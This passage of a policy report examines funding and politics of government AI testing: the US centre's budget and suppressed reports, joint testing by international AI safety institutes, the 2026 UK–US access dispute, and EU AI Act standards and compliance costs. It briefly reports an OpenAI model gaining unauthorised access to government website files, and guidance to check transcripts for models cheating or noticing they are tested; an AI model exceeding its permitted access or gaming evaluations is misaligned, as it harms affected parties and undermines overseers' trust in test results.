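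The $1.1 billion and NIST's 2026 total of $1.847 billion may not cover the same things, so the cut may be less steep than it looks. The Senate Appropriations Committee counted $1.25 billion of the 2026 total as research, which is much closer to the new figure. The text is only a committee proposal, and the two chambers still have to agree on a final version.

Congress had passed none of its regular 2027 spending bills when the fiscal year began. A stopgap law funds military construction until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). If the same terms apply to the Commerce Department, the centre is still running on about $10 million a year, six months after Obernolte and Trahan proposed $100 million.

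### Why the American reports stopped

The US centre lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer reported that the administration's hostility to that company was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

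In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a web page about the centre's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Members of Congress began asking why in August. According to Transformer's sources, the centre was still testing models and doing research, but the public could no longer see the results.

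A shortage of money can't explain this. The centre's appropriation was the same in 2026 as in the two years before, and the loan had raised its total budget. Publishing a report also costs very little once the testing is over. With another $90 million from a donor in June, the centre could have tested more models, but the administration could still have withheld every result.

Funding is a better explanation for differences in the testing itself. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. The British institute has more than three times the staff, so it should find more. The American ban on reports doesn't directly affect these lists, but they are an imperfect measure because the developers may have left out findings that the centre passed on.

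At the $4,000 a week per tester assumed earlier, $10 million would employ 48 people for a year and leave nothing for computing, or it would buy 57 of the $175,000 tests in the earlier example. The centre can therefore afford to test the main American models, but would struggle to also study foreign models, write guidance and advise other agencies.

Recruitment is part of the problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the House Science Committee in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said people who can test models can easily earn more at private companies, and suggested bringing them in temporarily. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would help by letting the centre set specialists' pay outside the usual federal scales, up to a cap, and by ending a limit of 15 on one type of expert appointment at NIST. Higher pay won't reassure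 candidates who are worried by Burns's short tenure.

OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which counts against the idea that developers want government testers to be underfunded. But the request would cost OpenAI little, since taxpayers would pay, and OpenAI could benefit from a capable federal centre that tested its rivals and made a clean result more credible to customers. OpenAI's position on the draft's fees would be better evidence of how much it values the testing, because OpenAI would pay part of them.

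### Closer to the White House

In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, according to the same report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to the people who make decisions on AI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

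The official had a point about decisions. The centre appears to have tested the model only days before the administration blocked Mythos and Fable, and its findings had little influence. Transformer described the outcome as a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Good tests are of little use if the government doesn't consult them, and officials who work near Kratsios may at least be heard.

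Supporters of the move also hope that it will bring more money. Kratsios has publicly argued for more resources, and a request from the president's office carries weight. But Congress appropriates the money, and the centre already had the support of senior House members from both parties. A spending ceiling and an overloaded timetable held them up, and a new reporting line wouldn't change either.

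Critics worry that political appointees will alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry, and the events of 2026 give them good reason. The White House removed one director, and the administration ended the public reports, before any of the three officials moved. So the danger of political control is better established than the promise of money, and keeping the centre inside the Commerce Department did little to protect it.

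Britain's experience suggests that an institute can be close to political leaders and still have its findings made public. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 the institute appointed an interim director who had worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Developers' safety reports still include the institute's findings. Ministers have evidently been content for the public to see them, though they could presumably change their minds.

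Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to another department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and its officials may not welcome a critical test result. The committee's bill calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Neither a study nor a move would help much if the same president appointed the new department's head. A separate bill from November would make reviews of powerful models mandatory but give the National Security Agency access to them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

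A law could protect the centre more directly by giving its director a fixed term and requiring it to publish its results. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would include the director in White House discussions of AI policy and require an annual report to Congress on the centre's budget and goals, but its clause on appointing the director sets no fixed term. Even with a budget of $100 million a year, the centre would need a company's permission under the draft to publish information the company had provided for its work.

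## Joint testing between countries and access to unreleased models

Governments with small testing budgets can do more testing by sharing the work with other governments, and they do this mainly through the Network. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched it in San Francisco in November 2024.

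The International Network of AI Safety Institutes does not seem to have a common budget. In its *Mission Statement*, members planned to cooperate "in line with our mandates" and to share research results "as appropriate", so each one decides how much staff time and computing to give. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* reports more than $11 million in funding at the launch, but for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images.

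When Britain became coordinator of the Network in December 2025, the UK government described the role as helping to shape rigorous ways of measuring AI. It did not mention any money to distribute or authority over other members. Two months later, NIST (2026) wrote that the US centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. Other members presumably look after their own interests too, and nobody can make any of them contribute.

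### Three joint exercises

The Network has published three joint testing exercises. All three mainly compared methods, and none was a safety check ahead of a model's release.

| | First (late 2024) | Second (early 2025) | Third (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models in each of two strands |
| Tests | School mathematics, reading comprehension and a test in 14 languages | 699 prompts on crime, privacy, copying and attempts to bypass safety rules, in ten languages | 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of information, in nine languages; 119 cybersecurity tasks |
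| Who ran the models | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with extra runs by Australia and Japan | Singapore, France and South Korea on fraud and leaks; UK, EU and Australia on cybersecurity |
| What other members did | Discussed methods and results | Translated prompts and judged responses | Translated and wrote tasks, judged responses and analysed results |

In the first exercise, the institutes gave one model the same mathematics problems and got different scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that Singapore measured 89.9% and the US 96.4%, although both had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The teams compared their code and logs and found that their software extracted answers differently and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

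The gap was even bigger on the reading test, where the US team scored the model at 82.7% and the British team at 73.3%, but neither team had made a mistake. The Americans had the model reason step by step and spent time refining detailed instructions, while the British gave it only basic ones. The British score is closer to what a casual user would get. The higher score is more useful when testing for a dangerous ability, because an attacker will refine the instructions too.

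The main difficulty in the second exercise was deciding which responses were acceptable. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and used a third model to judge the responses, with people checking its verdicts. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English. People and the judging model disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15% of Telugu ones. They disagreed most often when the tested model opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judging model accepted the response because of the warning.

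National law also affected the results. Canadian staff judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law, under which some prompts meant to describe misuse did not. One concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

The third exercise tested agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that, in the strand on fraud and leaks, one model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%. Some of the failures came from the test itself. Members had to translate about 1,000 simulated tools as well as the tasks, and sometimes translated a name in a task but not in the tool it referred to. On ambiguous everyday tasks, an agent that could not operate a tool failed the safety test, so a bad translation could look like unsafe behaviour.

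In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, the EU and Australia gave two open models ten attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Scores had almost stopped rising by 1 million tokens, and attempts beyond the fifth did little to reduce uncertainty. Testers with small budgets could therefore use five attempts of 1 million tokens each, which would cut the maximum per task by 80%, from 25 million tokens to 5 million.

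Applying those limits to a frontier model would be risky. Both open models did badly on the harder of the two cybersecurity tests, and a stronger model may make better use of a large budget, as GPT-6 Astra did on the Erdős problems.

### Who runs the models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published record of the three exercises to code what each member did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from judging responses to writing tasks and tools on fraud, but there is no record of it running a model.

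The paper distinguishes authority over a test's design from control of the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs. In 12 African evaluation projects, groups that had authority over the design but did not control these resources never achieved more than partial independence. On this view, Kenya's staff can be credited as co-authors of a joint report and still be unable to repeat the test without help.

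The evidence for that is incomplete. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the division of labour does not show whether Kenya could have run the tests itself. The reports on the second and third exercises do not credit Canada with running models either, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Letting a different member run part of each exercise would make joint testing somewhat less efficient but spread the skills more widely. A member that only translates and judges gets little practice at running tests, and would struggle to continue if the leading institute stopped. A good reason to let one institute run everything is that it keeps the infrastructure consistent. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* concluded that consistent infrastructure makes joint testing more efficient, and the first exercise showed how easily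 separate set-ups produce different scores.

### What the 2026 guidance asks for

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) covers many of the problems that came up in the exercises. It asks evaluators to:

- define what they want to measure before they start, and check that the chosen test measures it
- refine their instructions to the model on one set of test items and report results from another
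- run each item several times
- check automated judges against human judgements on a representative sample
- keep full logs, with the model version, the provider and all settings
- read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or noticed that it was in a test.

Much of this is cheap. Keeping logs requires little more than storage and discipline, and the small trial runs that the guidance recommends save money by catching errors before the full run.

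Human checking is affordable if evaluators check only a sample. The second exercise had up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages for two models, or about 14,000 responses. At two minutes each, checking them all would take 466 hours and cost about $47,000 at the $4,000 a week assumed earlier. Checking a tenth would cost about $4,700. Finding Telugu and Kiswahili speakers who can recognise a harmful answer may be harder than paying them, and ten governments can find them more easily than one.

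A small institute is more likely to run short of test tasks. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. As a rule of thumb, the guidance suggests refining the set-up on 70–80% of the tasks and reporting results from the remaining 20–30%. That would leave about 40 tasks for the reported results and raise the margin to about 15 points. To get back to 8 points, the institute would need roughly 600 tasks in total, and the extra ones would have to be written or translated. The guidance allows other splits, but an institute that uses fewer tasks for refinement may draw out less of the model's ability.

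The guidance notes that many evaluators have little money, but doesn't specify which practices they should prioritize or whether a lower-compute version of a test still counts as good practice. Until the Network settles this, a small institute that saves money by running each item once can't be sure that others will accept its results.

### Shared software

With Inspect, UK AISI's free testing framework, a new institute can start testing without writing its own software to query models, handle errors and log results. Inspect also comes with many public tests. Moonshot, which Singapore used to run the second exercise and much of the third, does a similar job and is also open source.

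UK AISI has since released an engineering playbook, which members saw at their meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The US centre also contributed. It is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, but the third used its version of the harder cybersecurity test.

Britain pays for Inspect, and several other national institutes use it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that it could become the industry standard and significantly lower costs for new testing firms, but only with sustained government support. If Britain cut the funding, users could keep their copies of the code, but someone would have to update it as models and tests change, and the Network seems to have no fund for that.

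### The dispute over access in 2026

UK AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the institute test it first. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model at its release. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

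On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and also gave as a reason that "they're American companies".

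The security concern is reasonable because a model that is good at finding software flaws can find them in American government systems, and officials need time to fix those flaws before more people can use the model. That same week, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

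The risk of wider access is a weaker reason to make British testers wait. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations, and a small team at an allied government's institute would probably add little to that risk. Time before release is also short, and if the American review used all of it, UK AISI could test only after release, when developers have less reason to delay for a bad result. The public would also lose information, because the US centre had stopped publishing its assessments in June.

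The American official said that reviewing first had been US policy "with every new frontier model", but Bloomberg called the request a change of policy. Both could be partly right if the US had reviewed earlier models quickly enough for Britain to test them before release too.

The British government avoided a public quarrel. It said it was still working closely with Washington and both companies, and that AI risks "do not stop at national borders". Meanwhile its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for the decision to be reversed, according to the Telegraph. On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report, the Telegraph reported that the White House had restored access. The next day Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

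The wait for Mythos 5.1 was at least 40 days from its launch, and it is unclear whether UK AISI has tested the model since.

Narayan was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models but did not promise that this access would last. He said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri judged that the institute could no longer take its access for granted. A British law could require companies that want to sell in Britain to submit their models, but the White House could still stop those models from leaving the United States.

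More money would not have prevented the dispute. UK AISI has several times the budget of the US centre and still had to wait for the American review. Britain regained access through diplomacy. The vulnerabilities that the institute had already found in American models may have helped, but the companies could have had those findings in September too, and the White House still made its request.

### Whether one country's test can stand in for another's

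Under mutual recognition, each government accepts the other's test results instead of repeating the tests. This saves money and could have made the September dispute less serious, because Britain could have relied on an American result while it waited.

To rely on a foreign result, a government has to know exactly what the other institute tested. According to the Network's guidance, the same model can have materially different abilities when served by different providers. A test with the safeguards switched off also measures something different from a test with them on. The government also needs some assurance that the tester did the work properly, and a published score alone would not provide it. In the first exercise, three of the leading institutes needed each other's code and logs to explain a gap of more than five points on school mathematics.

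Accreditation could provide part of that assurance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's national accreditation body certify private testing firms, and governments could agree to recognise each other's certificates. But if a government withholds its institute's results, as the US was doing in the autumn of 2026, accreditation helps another country only if that country receives the results privately.

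Governments will find it hardest to recognize each other's tests of the most dangerous abilities, because those tests are often secret. Canada's institute advises evaluators to withhold sensitive material, such as biological and cybersecurity test questions, because publishing it could help attackers and let future models learn the answers. That is sound advice, but another government can't check a test it isn't allowed to see. Britain and the United States could probably show each other such tests, since they already share intelligence and have tested a model together. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported that they had jointly tested an Anthropic model by November 2024. Kenya is less likely to see such tests, so recognition may come most easily to the countries that can best afford their own.

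National security tests may not transfer even between close allies. If the US government tests whether a model can break into American systems, Britain learns little about its own systems from the result. The US would also be reluctant to share a list of weaknesses it had not yet fixed.

Governments could more easily accept each other's measurements than each other's judgments about what is harmful. Canada could accept Singapore's count of how often a model helps someone copy a poem and still decide that copying *The Waste Land* is harmless. The shared test whose cost was estimated earlier could work this way if the lead institute shared its logs.

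Recognition would also be more useful if tests were compulsory. In trade, a recognised certificate spares a manufacturer a second legally required test. Most pre-release testing of AI models is voluntary, so a British result does not exempt a developer from any required test in Japan or Canada.

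## Technical standards and recommendations: who writes them, who adopts them and what compliance costs

Governments could rely on each other's tests more easily if testers and developers followed the same technical standards. A technical standard turns a broad aim, such as careful risk management, into requirements that an outsider can check. Most standards are voluntary, but some have legal effects in the EU.

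### From a principle to a requirement

The best-known international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the standards organisations ISO and IEC published in 2023. It covers how an organisation that uses or builds AI should assign responsibility, assess risks and review its own performance. An organisation can hire a certification body to check that it meets the standard. The certificate covers how the organisation works, so a certified company could still release a model that fails a safety test.

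A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and approved to support a particular law. Anyone who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume the product or company complies with the part of the law that the standard covers. The first one for the EU's AI Act, EN 18286, supports Article 17, which requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, to have a quality management system.

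| Step | What happened with EN 18286 |
|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asked for standards in May 2023 and updated the request in June 2025 |
| Draft | A working group of the European committee JTC 21 wrote the text |
| Public enquiry | The standards bodies announced in October 2025 that they would soon open the draft to comments |
| Adoption and publication | The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and published it that month |
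| Legal effect | The Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026 |

The adoption and application dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The process took about 41 months from the first request and produced a standard for one article of the Act.

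JTC 21 belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. It can adopt international standards directly, which would have been quicker, but the European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said the two texts differ fundamentally in their purpose and in what they mean by "risk". ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company that has paid for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably reuse much of the work, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity with Article 17.

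The Commission checks a finished standard against a list of criteria before citing it. For example, the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible. The Seoul promise to consider external evaluations "as appropriate" would fail the wording criterion.

### Who pays for the experts

Standards committees don't normally pay the people who write the drafts. Their employers lend them to the committee, or they volunteer their own time. If an expert costs €100,000 a year in pay and overheads and spends one day a week on a committee for three years, the employer spends €60,000. A large technology company can afford to send several people and has good reason to, since the standard may determine how it has to build its products. A firm with eight employees would lose 2.5% of its working time by sending one person for one day a week.

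The EU tries to correct for this with grants to four organisations that speak for groups with less money. The Commission's reply gives these yearly averages:

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 |

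The total is about €4.2 million, and it has to cover every kind of standard, from toys to machinery. At €100,000 per expert, ETUC's grant would pay for fewer than four people. ECOS gets more than twice as much as ETUC but seems only to monitor the AI standards, while ETUC leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness. So the size of a grant is a poor guide to how much of it goes to AI. Individual standards experts can also get help from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists Christian Grafenauer, the convenor for EN 18286, among the programme's fellows.

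Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks business lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated JTC 21. The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the committee's experts, according to a questionnaire the task group launched in March 2025.

That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The Commission holds no official statistics on who the experts work for, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each one. An "independent" may be a consultant to a large technology company, which is why the campaigners want consultants to name their clients. A headcount also gives the same weight to someone who attends twice a year as to someone who drafts every week. Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for risk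 management, quality management and conformity assessment, which is evidence against complete domination by big companies.

Outsiders can't settle the question because they can't see the membership list, agendas or minutes. The Commission argues that it must refuse access to these documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Standards bodies sell their texts, and DIN (2026), the German member, lists the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. Standards-making is therefore secretive partly because of how standards bodies make money, and a government that wanted open drafting might have to replace some of that income.

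In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), ISO and IEC responded with a legal challenge, which leaves the present business model in doubt. On the Commission's reading, a standard joins EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, after drafting is over. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) pointed out that the court had not ruled on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

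### The missed dates

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's first deadline for the high-risk standards, April 2025, and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). When it was updated, only EN 18286 was available as a harmonised standard, and the others were still in development.

The work had fallen behind schedule well before the deadlines passed. Soon after legislators adopted the Act in 2024, the Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that drafting was slower than participants had expected and that they often struggled to agree even on which standards to write. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and has followed the process closely, blamed the complexity of the standards, the limited resources of the standards bodies and the need for consensus in an unusually large committee.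 Parts of the Act also had no counterpart in existing international work. In a later article, Smith described heated arguments among the hundreds of experts over working methods and participation rules.

More money would have helped with one of these causes, the limited resources. It might have paid for full-time drafters, whereas volunteers have to fit the work around their jobs. It would have done less to resolve the disagreements, and adding experts could have made consensus harder to reach. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together, faults of a kind that a small paid team might have avoided.

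CEN and CENELEC eventually chose something similar. In October 2025 they asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and allowed a standard to skip its final vote if the public enquiry went well, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Two weeks earlier they had postponed new AI proposals unrelated to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). They aimed to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026.

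If a standard skips the final vote, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If a consumer group finds a serious gap, the Commission could therefore cite the standard before anyone has fixed it. The Commission's review might catch the problem, but the Commission says it can't dictate technical content. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this new procedure could undermine consensus.

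### Late standards or lower costs

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, now start on 2 August 2028.

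Officials gave unfinished standards as the main reason for delaying the EU's high-risk AI rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, wanted "standards, specifications and guidelines" in place first, as quoted in TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. In the law's second recital, an explanatory clause, the European Union also attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to late standards and the late creation of national supervisory arrangements.

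The record supports this explanation. The standards were late, for reasons that had been visible since 2024. The Commission also missed its own deadline for guidance on high-risk systems, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. A European Parliament summary shows that the original proposal tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support, as one would expect if missing standards were the problem.

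There is also good evidence that cutting costs was a goal in itself. In its presentation *Digital Omnibus* (2025), the European Commission forecast that businesses would save €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, though that figure covers the whole digital package, not just the AI changes. Niestadt (2026) writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the AI amendments aim both to fix implementation problems and to reduce the regulatory burden.

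The clearest evidence is in the amendments that late standards don't explain. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists several. Providers have to register less information. Relief once limited to small and medium-sized firms, including simpler technical documents and lower fines, now extends to companies with up to 749 employees, within financial limits.

The role of lobbying is harder to interpret. Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027* (2025) reported that the proposal to delay the rules followed pressure from Big Tech. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, cited an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl which found that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. These figures show who had access, but businesses would have asked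 for meetings whether or not the standards were late. The industry group Chamber of Progress, quoted by IAPP, wanted enforcement to wait "until the right guidance and standards are in place", but a company that mainly wanted to save money would make the same argument.

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind that chatbots run on, offer a better way to separate the two motives, because standards were missing there too. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models. Their developers' main duties still applied from August 2025, and the Commission offered a code of practice as a practical substitute, so missing standards did not make a delay unavoidable. (Fines for these developers are covered later in the report, under laws that pay for audits.)

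The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" for high-risk systems if the standards bodies fail, but in February 2026 the Commission wasn't planning to use that power and preferred guidance. High-risk systems range from recruitment software to critical infrastructure, so writing specifications for them would have been a big job, and the Commission could reasonably doubt that it would finish faster than JTC 21. Late standards seem to have created a real problem, and the EU seems to have chosen a remedy that addressed it while also cutting costs, which it wanted to do as well.

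As a cost-cutting measure alone, the Omnibus would be a modest achievement. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes more cosmetic than real. The duties will still take effect, and the new dates may cause the same problem again if the remaining standards are delayed much further.

### What compliance might cost a firm

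*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes two often-cited forecasts from earlier studies, that complying with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and that it could add up to 17% to the cost of developing an affected system.

Both figures are upper limits, and they agree only for fairly large projects, since €400,000 is 17% of about €2.4 million. For a system that cost €600,000 to develop, 17% is €102,000, about a quarter of the higher figure. Neither figure is much use without information about what the firm already does. A maker of medical devices probably has a quality management system, trained staff and years of records. A start-up with none of these has to pay for all of them, so an estimate based on the start-up will greatly overstate the device maker's cost. Who paid for a study also matters, because a government defending its law and an industry group opposing it would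 choose different assumptions.

Nobody can check these forecasts against the actual full cost yet, because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027. Firms that prepared early spent money before most of the standards were available, and may have to redo some of the work. The price of the draft standard is one of the few observed costs, and it is tiny compared with the forecasts.

Small firms pay more for compliance relative to their size because much of the work is the same whether a firm has one customer or a thousand. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) notes that small firms also often lack the legal expertise to interpret the Act.

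This example uses an invented firm with eight employees, annual sales of €1.2 million and one product, which ranks job applicants. One employee's working day costs the firm €400. All the figures below are assumptions except the price of a standard, which is based on DIN's prices.

| Item | Starting from nothing | With existing quality controls, templates and free standards |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | €40,000 (100 days) | €16,000 (40 days) |
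| Risk management and technical documents | €24,000 (60 days) | €14,000 (35 days) |
| Tests of accuracy, robustness and bias | €20,000 (50 days) | €20,000 (50 days) |
| Legal advice | €15,000 | €8,000 |
| Five standards at €150 each | €750 | €0 |
| Total | €99,750 | €58,000 |

Starting from nothing, the firm spends 8.3% of a year's sales on compliance. The 210 working days are roughly a year's work for one of its eight employees. The help in the second column cuts the bill by 42%. Nearly all the savings come from less staff time and legal advice, while free standards save under 1% of the original bill. The tests cost the same in both columns because a template can't show whether the software rejects too many women.

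Now suppose a company with €100 million in sales makes a similar product and spends about €200,000 on compliance, twice as much as the small firm. That is 0.2% of its sales, so the small firm spends about 40 times as much as a share of sales.

### Whether relief helps or weakens the rule

The case for cost relief is that a rule does little good if small firms can't work out how to follow it. The Act already requires governments to offer training and channels for questions. The Commission has opened a service desk and is due to provide standard templates, and firms with fewer than 10 employees and under €2 million in turnover can use a simplified quality management system, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). The eight-person firm would qualify, and if it could halve its paperwork this way, it would have more money for the tests, which do the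 most to protect job applicants.

Templates can also make it easier to produce good documents without changing the product, which is the decoupling described earlier. Automated compliance checkers carry a similar risk. They use a firm's questionnaire answers or uploaded documents to assess whether it complies with the Act, and a mistake could leave the firm believing it complies when it does not. But a small firm with no lawyer may otherwise do nothing, so an imperfect tool is probably still an improvement if a regulator can correct its mistakes.

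Later deadlines are harder to defend as a way of saving money. Suppose the eight-person firm would spend €16,000 a year keeping its system up to date. A 16-month delay saves about €21,000 of that, and paying the initial €99,750 later saves about €6,000 more at 5% interest. The firm still has to pay the rest. If it had prepared for the August 2026 deadline, it had already spent most of the money when the Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before that deadline, so the delay rewarded competitors that had waited.

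A firm can save far more by launching before the new deadline. The high-risk rules don't apply to systems already on the market when the duties start, unless the maker later changes those systems significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if they aren't changed. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that recruitment software launched before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" if it doesn't change substantially. The original Act contained the same exemption, but the Omnibus gave firms another 16 months to use it.

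The exemption saves the eight-person firm the full €99,750 plus €16,000 a year. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that it gives companies an incentive to launch the riskiest systems early, because those systems have the most obligations. Software companies often update their products, so some will lose the exemption or fall behind rivals by trying to keep it. The number depends on how regulators define a significant change.

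Regulatory sandboxes seem a better trade-off. A firm develops its system under a regulator's supervision and can find out early what the regulator expects. This takes public money and officials' time, but the firm still has to meet the rule. The Omnibus postponed the sandboxes as well, and national governments now have until August 2027 to set them up, as Pala (2026) reported in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*. A country that uses all of that time will leave its firms four months to use the sandbox before the first high-risk duties apply.

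The example suggests spending public money on templates, advice and sandboxes, making standards free as a cheap addition, and being much more careful with exemptions. Free access may matter more to trade unions, journalists and researchers than to firms, because these groups could then check the standards a company claims to follow.

### Take-up of the international recommendations

Endorsements of an international recommendation are easier to count than the actions that follow. The OECD Principles have 47 adherents and 193 states adopted UNESCO's Recommendation, but these figures don't show whether a government has passed a law, hired staff or spent any money to implement either one.

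Membership of the Network gives a rough comparison, because a member needs a working institute. Only nine countries and the EU belong, which shows how much shorter the list becomes when joining requires staff. This isn't a compliance rate, since neither text requires a testing institute and a government can act on them in other ways, such as training judges or regulating public contracts. A better measure for the OECD text would count new laws, offices and budgets and, following Downs and colleagues, exclude whatever a government was already doing before it signed.

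The OECD has opened a voluntary reporting framework in which companies describe how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code. Filing a report takes some staff time and gives customers and regulators a set of answers to compare. But companies write their own answers, and a company with something to hide can choose not to take part. The reports would be more useful if they included the names of outside testers and the dates of their tests, which British lawmakers asked Google to provide.

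UNESCO offers governments a readiness assessment, which reviews a country's laws, institutions and skills and recommends what to do next. The assessment can help a country with few specialists, and it is sensible for a donor to fund because the cost is limited and the product is clear. But it only identifies what a country needs. If it recommends a regulator with 20 technical staff, the useful figure two years later is how many of them the government has hired. A poor country may need outside money for those salaries for longer than the assessment took to complete.

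## United Nations funds and pledges for AI governance

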